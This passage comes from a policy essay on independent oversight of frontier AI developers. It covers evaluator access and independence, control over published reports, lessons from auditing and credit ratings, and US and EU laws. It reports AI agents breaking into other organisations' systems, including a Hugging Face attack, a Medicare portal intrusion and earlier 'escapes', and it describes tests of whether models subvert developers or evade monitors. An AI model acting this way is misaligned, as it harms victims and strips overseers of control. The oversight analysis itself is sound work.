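| **What if they object?** | Unsettled in September | They can report how OpenAI's limits affected their conclusions | OpenAI's protocol for disputes | Appeal to executives, then to the Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's protocol for disputes |

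Anthropic promises the widest access, but its choice of Accenture as evaluator is hard to defend on independence. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least a billion dollars in evaluation over five years. In December 2025, Anthropic also announced a joint business group with Accenture and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). A harsh report about Claude would therefore hurt part of Accenture's business.

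On the day of the Faculty announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter setting minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. One was that evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the developers, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. Accenture appears to fail this condition. However, a large consulting firm can hire and train people much faster than a nonprofit, and Anthropic says funding should eventually come from a shared pool or from governments.

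Evaluators who refuse a developer's money can still face doubts about their independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Since evaluators can sympathize with a developer that doesn't pay them, it also helps to publish who they are and where they used to work.

Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI is hardly an outside check, because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for the findings and will use them to improve safety. Zvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over five billion dollars. The work may still be valuable. A company can reasonably hire outside specialists to debug its models, but it shouldn't count their work as an outside check.

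### Altman's pledge and the actual terms

On 12 September, Sam Altman committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, Transluce said its own access was "not comparable" to that. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, with access to a few models and their raw written reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

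METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR proposed. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR wanted a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, ideally with the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, still depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

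Apollo has the most ambitious task. A team of six will spend four months testing four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The design is good because each claim could turn out to be false. But OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

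If another employee approaches Apollo, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected to this in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, saying that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The restriction seems particularly unwise after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over what they had shared with outsiders, since an engineer with something awkward to report may not want the company told first.

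One of the three, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised that access.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. All of this may be true, and starting small is sensible when nobody has much experience, but the access still isn't employee-like. OpenAI could have said that it was beginning with less than Altman promised.

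Zvi welcomes the agreements as voluntary work with credible partners but judges that they do not meet the pledge. That seems right. The follow-up planned with Transluce for early 2027, with broader access over about eight weeks, will help show whether OpenAI is moving towards or away from the pledge.

### Who controls the report

Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had apparently shifted in talks with some evaluators.

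Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. If Anthropic counts Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, as a new firm, Faculty needs Anthropic's approval to publish. OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports, and said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

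In the summer trial at OpenAI, METR and Redwood wrote a 61-page report for the company and agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, though they expected more openness in future.

A company can reasonably have some control over when outsiders publish, since it needs time to repair a flaw before anyone describes it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessment include such a period. The period should have a fixed end, because otherwise a company that never repairs the flaw can postpone the report forever.

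Charnock and colleagues would let the developer redact a narrow class of sensitive information, and let evaluators state whether the redactions affect their conclusions. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI comes fairly close to this. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, but it can redact the evidence for a finding, and readers then have to take the conclusion on trust.

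Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo would need to find the gap in the logs or get OpenAI to attest to it. This guards against publishing one person's faulty memory. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse.

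The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is more worrying. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, and some employees would restrict future models to internal use. The public may therefore hear nothing about the models that most need checking. The Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete report, which makes the ban less harmful only if the committee acts on it.

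A company can influence an outside report without editing it. METR and Redwood said of their Hugging Face investigation that they removed nothing important to their conclusions at OpenAI's request. But they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgment calls in drafting and redacting the report. Neither organisation was working for a fee that OpenAI could withdraw, but OpenAI could still decide whether to invite them back, which matters a great deal to researchers who want to study these systems.

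### Testing a model is different from checking a company

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add to the evidence about their capabilities and safeguards. Such an evaluation can show that a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, but not whether the company ran the tests its framework requires or whether the right person approved the release.

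*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), by Aidan Homewood and colleagues, describes a review that would answer these questions, in which an independent reviewer checks whether a company is following its own safety framework. For GPT-5.4 Pro, the reviewer would have asked for the safety tests that OpenAI never published and learned within a day or so whether they existed. For Astra, the reviewer would have had to decide whether OpenAI could restart its large training run before revising its framework.

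That second decision is much harder because the framework is ambiguous. Homewood and colleagues discuss how reviewers might assess compliance and how much they should disclose, and offer minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive options for each. Under any of these options, a reviewer should report an ambiguous rule as ambiguous, because a company that can supply its own interpretation during the review will seldom fail it.

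Compliance is also easy when the rules are as loose as xAI's. A model can do well on a test even if its developer ignores its own procedures, and nobody will know whether the next model was tested at all. Someone judging a developer therefore needs both compliance checks and model tests.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, combined them in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), written with dozens of co-authors. They want auditors to use secure access to private information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The framework's four assurance levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company were trying to deceive the auditors. Brundage also founded AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight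 and Governance*, 2026).

Without the levels, "independently audited" could mean either six days of supervised reading or a permanent team with its own access to the logs. OpenAI's agreements last weeks or months and cover selected material, so they belong towards the lower end. None of the four agreements is designed mainly to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that embedded evaluators can "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments". But the tasks Anthropic lists for Faculty are mostly model tests: evaluating and attacking models, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards.

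### What payment did to auditors and rating agencies

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had unusually good access to Enron. Its staff worked in Enron's headquarters, and for some years it handled the company's internal auditing as well as the outside audit. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $52 million, slightly more than half of which was for consulting and other non-audit work. According to the Powers Report, Andersen earned $5.7 million over several years for advice on the partnerships that Enron used to misstate its accounts.

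People at Andersen, including Carl Bass of its central group of accounting experts, objected to how Enron accounted for some of its deals. The local team overrode Bass, and after Enron complained, Andersen removed him from the account in early 2001. Around the same time, Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron. They noted that its fees could reach 100 million dollars a year and decided to keep it as a client.

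Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron, collapsed in 2002. Its reputation was worth far more than Enron's fees, but the partner in charge of the account depended on Enron for his standing within the firm. He would have received little credit for losing the client to save the firm from a scandal that might never happen. An AI evaluator whose largest contract is with one developer could have the same problem, even if its founders are sincere.

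One scandal doesn't show that fees usually corrupt auditors. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), by Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam, found no sign that auditors who earned more from consulting were less willing to warn that a struggling company might fail. Auditors who stay silent risk lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and most of the time that may be enough to make them speak up. An AI evaluator today faces much less of either risk, because few people can tell whether its report was wrong.

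Credit-rating agencies offer better evidence on how payment affects judgment, because who paid them changed. They rate how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and for decades they sold those ratings to investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

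That doesn't prove the new ratings were worse, since the old ones may have been too harsh. But before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave their top grade, triple-A, to huge numbers of securities built from risky mortgages. The official US inquiry into the crisis reported in 2011 that Moody's had rated about 30 mortgage-related securities triple-A every working day in 2006. About 83% of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A that year were later downgraded.

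Analysts at the agencies could adjust the results of their statistical models. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang studied 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans and bonds cut into slices of different risk. A leading agency often gave the top grade to a larger share of a bundle than its main model supported. The usual explanations did not account for this, and the bundles with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. So if the analysts were using better information to correct the model, they did not succeed.

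An issuer that disliked a likely credit rating could take its business to another agency. AI developers can switch evaluators more easily, since no rule yet defines who counts as a qualified evaluator. A developer could renew only the agreements that went smoothly, without ever asking anyone to change a finding.

### Boeing and delegated checking

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying new aircraft on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and the FAA could never hire enough engineers to replace them. But Boeing paid the employees who represented the FAA there. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents reported feeling undue pressure from the company.

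Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, and some of the FAA's specialists did not learn of the change. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, a delay that Boeing judged could be catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the result and did not tell the agency. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

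Delegation had worked tolerably well for decades, and flying remained very safe by historical standards. It failed here because the FAA relied on Boeing to tell it which parts of the design deserved attention. Outside evaluators at AI developers are in much the same position when the company selects the transcripts they see. In their Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood received a more complete set only on their third visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. A less careful team on a two-day visit might have accepted the incomplete set.

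Evaluators should be able to draw their own sample from the original records. They also need a complete list, for example of every training run in the past quarter, so they can see what the company left out of the material it selected.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence that different terms can produce honest checking comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested another arrangement with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

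Researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat under new auditing rules for two years. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly. Independent engineers re-measured pollution at a random sample of plants soon after the audit, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

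At plants under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from their chimneys. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Careless measurement would have scattered them on both sides of it, so the auditors were probably inventing the numbers, or not measuring at all.

Under the old rules, about 29% of readings across the pollutants falsely showed a plant complying with the standard. Auditors were 80% less likely to make such a false report under the new rules. Firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones. This is probably the most useful result for anyone choosing an AI evaluator, because it suggests that giving ordinary firms a reason to be honest matters more than looking for honest firms.

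The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate figures. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

The plants were assigned to the two groups by chance, so other differences between them are unlikely to explain the result. But the researchers introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and re-measurement together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Central payment without re-measurement might have freed auditors to report honestly but also let them skip the plant visits.

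The same economists later tested whether more inspections would help, in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). They doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. Inspectors had already been using their own judgment to find the worst offenders, and the random visits found fewer of them. For AI developers, this suggests choosing the evaluator by a rule and letting the evaluator decide where to look.

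### A pool for a handful of developers

An AI pool could copy the fixed fee fairly easily. Every developer above a certain size would pay an amount based on something unrelated to the findings, such as the computing power it uses for training. A body that neither developers nor evaluators control would hold the money, since the developers could otherwise agree among themselves to underfund the pool. Each developer should commit to several years of contributions so that it can't withdraw after a bad report.

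A shortage of qualified evaluators is probably a bigger obstacle than money. If Anthropic put the $1 billion it plans to invest with Accenture into a pool for outside evaluation, the pool would have $200 million a year for five years. That would pay for 400 evaluators at $500,000 a year each, including equipment. There are probably fewer qualified people than that outside the developers now, since METR and Redwood could send one researcher each to test OpenAI's monitors and Apollo's whole team has six people. The pool would have to spend much of its early budget on training evaluators.

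Random assignment is harder with so few evaluators. Suppose there are six qualified organisations and the pool has to assign one to OpenAI. One of them sells OpenAI other services, another has just hired two of its former employees, and a third is working at Anthropic and can't move until a cooling-off period ends. That leaves three to choose from at random, and OpenAI knows all of them well. Reuters reported that the companies were discussing a ban on evaluators working at two developers at the same time, which would protect trade secrets but leave even fewer evaluators to choose from.

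The pool could make up for this by randomly drawing each team's evaluators from several organisations, so that no single organisation controls the relationship with a developer. It could also randomly select training runs for the team to examine in depth, alongside those the team chooses. Nobody should lead the evaluation of the same developer for more than perhaps two years.

Re-checking needs the most adaptation. In Gujarat a second engineer could measure the same chimney and compare readings, but no instrument can measure whether a model is deceptive. A second team could still repeat part of an evaluation without seeing the first team's conclusions. The pool could also plant known problems and see whether the evaluators find them. For example, a trusted engineer could add transcripts of a misbehaving agent to the records. Evaluators who find the planted problems should be paid more, as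 Gujarat's accurate auditors were in the second year, and those who miss most of them should lose work.

Developers would have to give access to whichever evaluator they were assigned. Gujarat's plants could not reject an audit firm just because they disliked it, but a developer that only volunteers for evaluation can reject an evaluator or give it less access. The pool's contract could require every contributing developer to accept any evaluator the pool assigns, unless the pool confirms a conflict of interest, and to give each evaluator the same minimum access. If a developer refused a request for further access, the evaluator would publish the refusal and the reason given.

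Pooling money does less to prevent bias that comes from evaluators' hopes for their own careers. An engineer on a nonprofit's salary may want a job at the company they are checking, and may soften their report even if the company never mentions one. Requiring evaluators to wait a year or two before taking such a job would help, but it would also make recruiting them harder in a field that is already short of people. Paying them close to what developers pay their own staff would make the restriction easier to accept, and would use some of the money that would otherwise go unspent because there are too few people to hire.

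## Attaching consequences to a bad decision

An outside evaluator can report that a developer broke its own rules, but someone else has to impose a penalty. In the United States, state attorneys general can seek fines, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers, and shareholders can sue over false statements or over directors who ignored a danger. In Europe, the European Commission can fine a developer and restrict its model. Each has to prove something different. In the United States, it is usually easier to penalize a developer for misrepresenting a decision than for making a bad one.

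### What the statutes require

The table compares the main laws. Its entries for the American laws rely on the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), and on the legislative summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). SB 813 and its companion, CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), are California's auditing laws of September 2026. The last column combines the EU's AI Act of 2024 with the Code of Practice of 2025, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act.

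| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Published** | Safety framework; a report with each new model, including risk results | The same, with the framework "in detail" | The same, plus a redacted audit report | A state register of AI auditors | Summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of the framework and model reports where needed |
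| **Reported privately** | Risks from internal use, every three months; critical safety incidents | The same, plus ownership and contacts | The same as New York | Yearly reports by designated auditors to the state | Full framework, model reports and serious incidents |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours | None | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
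| **Audits** | None required | None required | Yearly, by an independent third party | Voluntary | Outside evaluation of models under the Code, with exceptions |
| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | None for going without an audit | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | State must set up the system by January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
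| **What it regulates** | Statements, and keeping one's own rules | The same | The same, with a check | The auditors | The decision as well as statements |

SB 53 and the other two state laws share most of their wording. Their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. All three laws require such a developer to publish a framework and follow it, but let the developer choose the thresholds and safeguards.

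Suppose a developer's framework says that the chief executive "will consider" test results before each release. The chief executive considers some alarming results for ten minutes and releases the model. If the company publishes an accurate summary of those results, it has probably complied with all three laws. It would face greater legal risk if it had promised to wait for a second test and skipped it, even if that test would have been pointless.

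The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than the amended act. It prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have let a court judge the decision to release. The amendments removed that prohibition. They also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to the present $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

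The narrower approach has some merit, because a judge would have a hard time deciding what risk from a new model is reasonable, and a company that fears being second-guessed might test less. But under this approach a cautious developer gets no credit for making strict promises and risks fines that a developer with vague promises will never face. xAI's phrase "may utilize", for example, carries very little legal risk under SB 53.

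The EU regulates the decision more directly. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Commission can demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the Code, signatories promise not to go ahead with a model unless they have judged the remaining risk acceptable. They write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so they still have a good deal of discretion. The Commission can fine a provider only if it shows that the provider broke its duties intentionally or negligently.

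The fines differ widely in size. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 3% of revenue is $600 million, while $1 million is less than half an hour's revenue. An American fine of $1 million would matter mostly because of the bad publicity and because the investigation might reveal documents.

None of the state laws lets an official halt a dangerous release. New York and Illinois do forbid a large developer to operate without a current disclosure statement, which lists details such as its owners and office addresses. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) adds that New York's law covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state, while California framed its law to reach beyond its borders. This difference probably matters little for a model that anyone can use online.

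### Audits required by law

Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Each year, an auditor must check whether the company has substantially complied with the law's duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor must also assess whether the senior people responsible for safety have enough power. The company pays the auditor but may not make the payment depend on the result.

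This is close to the compliance review that Homewood and colleagues proposed, but it has two weaknesses. The act bars the auditor and the company from having a "financial interest" in each other but does not define the term. Owning shares clearly counts, but a shared sales business like Accenture's with Anthropic may not. The company also chooses its auditor and can choose a different one the next year, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

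The other weakness is that the attorney general, who decides whether to sue, may be unable to read the passage that would justify suing, at least until a court orders the developer to hand it over. The developer publishes a redacted copy of its report, and the Illinois General Assembly gave the attorney general access to the report only "with redactions". The developer must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

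California is regulating auditors before requiring anyone to hire one. AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors with standards for independence, and SB 813 has the state designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted by MLex (2026), calls this the first step towards future auditing rules and expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". This order makes sense if there are too few qualified auditors, but it will do nothing about a bad decision made in the meantime.

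Under a more worrying provision in an early version of SB 813, a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from a certified model would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. This would have given developers equally strong reasons to get certified and to look for the most lenient certifier. According to the CalMatters record, legislators removed the provision.

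People harmed by a model can still sue under ordinary law, although the New York and Illinois acts explicitly create no new right to do so. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o to launch before a rival. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Plaintiffs can sue only after someone has been hurt, and they have to prove that the company was careless or its product defective, and that this caused the harm. That is hard, but they can demand internal documents, and a record showing that managers dismissed a warning would greatly help their case.

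### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was probably the first public test of SB 53. The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for a model that OpenAI considered unable to work independently for long periods.

Only California's attorney general can take this to court. He would not have to prove that the model hurt anyone or, going by the law's text, that OpenAI acted in bad faith. SB 53 excuses a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances, but this exception covers only false or misleading statements, not a failure to follow the framework. If a judge rejected OpenAI's reading, the company's sincerity would probably reduce the fine without preventing it.

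OpenAI could still win the dispute, either over what its own text means or over the facts. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the internal experts who found no long-range autonomy included the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first in international tests of autonomous work. The advisory group's notes would help settle the matter. If notes written before the release discuss what the rule meant, OpenAI's account becomes much more believable, but if nobody raised the question until the complaint arrived, that account looks like an excuse.

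In February 2026, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No lawsuit or settlement appears to have followed by late November, and in September Not For Private Gain still described the violation as something "some have claimed". An investigator may have looked at the file and found OpenAI's reading reasonable, or nobody may have looked at it. The state could clear this up by publishing a short letter whenever it closes a serious complaint, without revealing the company's secrets. Other developers would then know how much ambiguity the state tolerates, which might count for or against publishing the letter.

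Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. The law also lets a company change its plan if it publishes a justification for any material change, but nobody has to accept the justification. For a model released today, the attorney general would presumably apply OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework, which is weaker in several places.

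### The Medicare portal

In the other case, an AI model gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of this only after a delay. The operator of such a portal needs to know quickly so it can check which records the model reached and fix the vulnerability before somebody else finds it.

American law would have done little to speed things up. In all three states, a "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe on the scale of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. No such harm is required if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that gets into a health portal and injures nobody doesn't easily fit any of these criteria, so the company could decide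 in good faith that it had nothing to report.

Even a reportable incident might not have reached the Australian government. SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to pass a report on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not list foreign governments. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which could perhaps include them. Both states keep the reports out of public records, so Australian officials could not have obtained one through a records request.

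Australia's rules have the same gap. Since 2018, an organisation that suspects a serious breach of personal data has had 30 days to assess it, and must then notify the privacy regulator and the people affected if serious harm is likely. But this duty falls on the organisation holding the data. The portal's operator can't assess a breach it hasn't noticed, and the AI developer that has noticed it may have no duty unless copies of the records ended up on its own systems. Criminal hacking laws are also a poor fit, since they generally require that a person intended the access.

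The EU's Code comes closest to covering such a case. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning that the model was involved, but they report to the AI Office, not to the victim.

When the reporting period starts also matters. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical incident, so a company gains time if its staff are slow to call something a critical incident. New York and Illinois count 72 hours from when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Judging the Medicare delay fairly would require knowing when somebody at the developer first saw the access, when somebody understood whose portal it was, and when the developer called Australia. A long gap between the first two dates suggests poor monitoring, while one between the last two is much harder to excuse.

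A better rule would require a developer that has reason to believe its model entered someone else's system without permission to tell the owner within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was harmed. The first message could be two lines, with details sent later. This would burden developers very little, and the Hugging Face attack suggests it would also help them, since OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers only after exchanging information with the victim.

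### A voluntary accord, a charity agreement and the FTC

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

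The accord has limited value. It gives journalists and investors a list of things to ask for, and a company that publicly promises to hire an external auditor and then doesn't may have misled people who relied on the promise. But a signatory can hire a friendly auditor and ignore the findings without breaking its promise.

OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general is a firmer promise because he agreed in return not to object to the company's restructuring. He also supervises charities, so he can demand information from the OpenAI Foundation and go to court if its directors neglect its mission. Delaware's attorney general obtained similar commitments. The two attorneys general secured 20 concessions in total, by Not For Private Gain's count.

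Some of these terms are easy to enforce, because anyone can check, for example, whether there is a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. The duty to ignore shareholders' interests in safety decisions is the hardest to enforce, because an attorney general would need minutes, messages or a witness to prove a director's motives. He could get further by asking for a written reason for each major safety decision and checking whether it would justify the decision if no revenue were at stake. Like the complaint over Codex, the memorandum depends on one elected official, who has many other things to do and may not want to fight one of his state's biggest companies.

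The FTC has broader reach. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. It has not announced any finding of wrongdoing. The main law it enforces prohibits unfair and deceptive practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and mattered to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

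A practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. The ban on unfair practices is the only part of American consumer law that could apply when a developer releases a system recklessly but describes it honestly. Unfairness is much harder to prove before anyone has been injured.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It negotiates an order instead, which often lasts 20 years, and breaking the order can be very expensive. Facebook accepted an order about its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. For an AI developer, an order requiring outside assessments of its safety practices could matter more than any fine under SB 53, although the seven years between Facebook's order and its payment would be a long time in the AI industry.

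### What shareholders can prove

Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026. Anyone who bought shares under its prospectus can sue it for their losses if the prospectus contained an important false statement or omission, even if Anthropic didn't intend to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company has no such defence. OpenAI reportedly plans to list in 2027 or sooner.

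Investors who sue over a statement made after the listing generally have to prove that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the truth caused their loss when it emerged. Courts also tend to dismiss claims over vague aspirations such as "We take safety seriously", so a company runs a greater legal risk if it makes a specific false statement such as "We tested every model before staff used it".

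Warnings can also be misleading. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that Facebook's investors could sue because the company had described the misuse of users' data as something that might happen when it already had. A developer should therefore be careful about writing that its models "could" break into other companies' systems if they have already done so.

These suits protect investors, so they punish only decisions that move the share price. A developer could take a serious risk with other people's lives, describe it accurately in a filing and owe its shareholders nothing. The threat of a suit still encourages some candour. Anthropic's filing mentioned a delay, for example, which made the delay easier to believe.

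Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to oversee the company, and these suits address the decision more directly. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Under a line of Delaware cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, directors are liable if they made no real effort to set up a system for bringing serious problems to the board, or if they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Plaintiffs must prove bad faith, not just carelessness, and most of these cases fail early.

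In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let a lawsuit go ahead that shareholders had brought against Boeing's directors after the two 737 MAX crashes. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss the subject, and had no procedure requiring managers to report on it. They also alleged that after the first crash the directors treated questions about the plane mainly as a public relations problem. Zurn ruled that, if these allegations were true, the directors had failed in their duty, both in how they oversaw safety and in how they responded to the first crash.

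The directors settled two months later for $237.5 million without admitting fault. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing, not to the families of the dead. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with safety expertise and set up an independent channel for employees' concerns. The case still showed every Delaware board that safety needs a place on its agenda when the company's product can kill people.

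OpenAI's directors would be in a stronger position than Boeing's because they have a Safety and Security Committee. A plaintiff would have to show that the committee heard about the agents' earlier escapes and did nothing or, if nobody told it, that the directors hadn't seriously tried to set up a reporting system. Anthropic's directors would want to be able to point to a rule that risky releases must come before them, which is another reason to write one.

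Delaware judges have been more reluctant to hold directors liable for bad business risks than for failures to obey the law. SB 53 makes a developer's framework legally binding, so a board that ignores repeated breaches of the framework is ignoring breaches of the law. SB 53 may therefore matter beyond its fines, by making directors easier to hold liable.

The Boeing plaintiffs could write such a detailed complaint because they had first used their right as shareholders to inspect company documents. In 2025, Delaware narrowed that right, mostly to formal material such as minutes and board papers. A board that receives written decision records is now easier to hold to account than one briefed by phone, and some directors will wrongly conclude that they should avoid written records.

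### Regulators who saw the problem

The power to punish does little if the people who hold it wait too long to use it. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. The bank had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. In April the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision of the bank, led by its vice chair Michael Barr.

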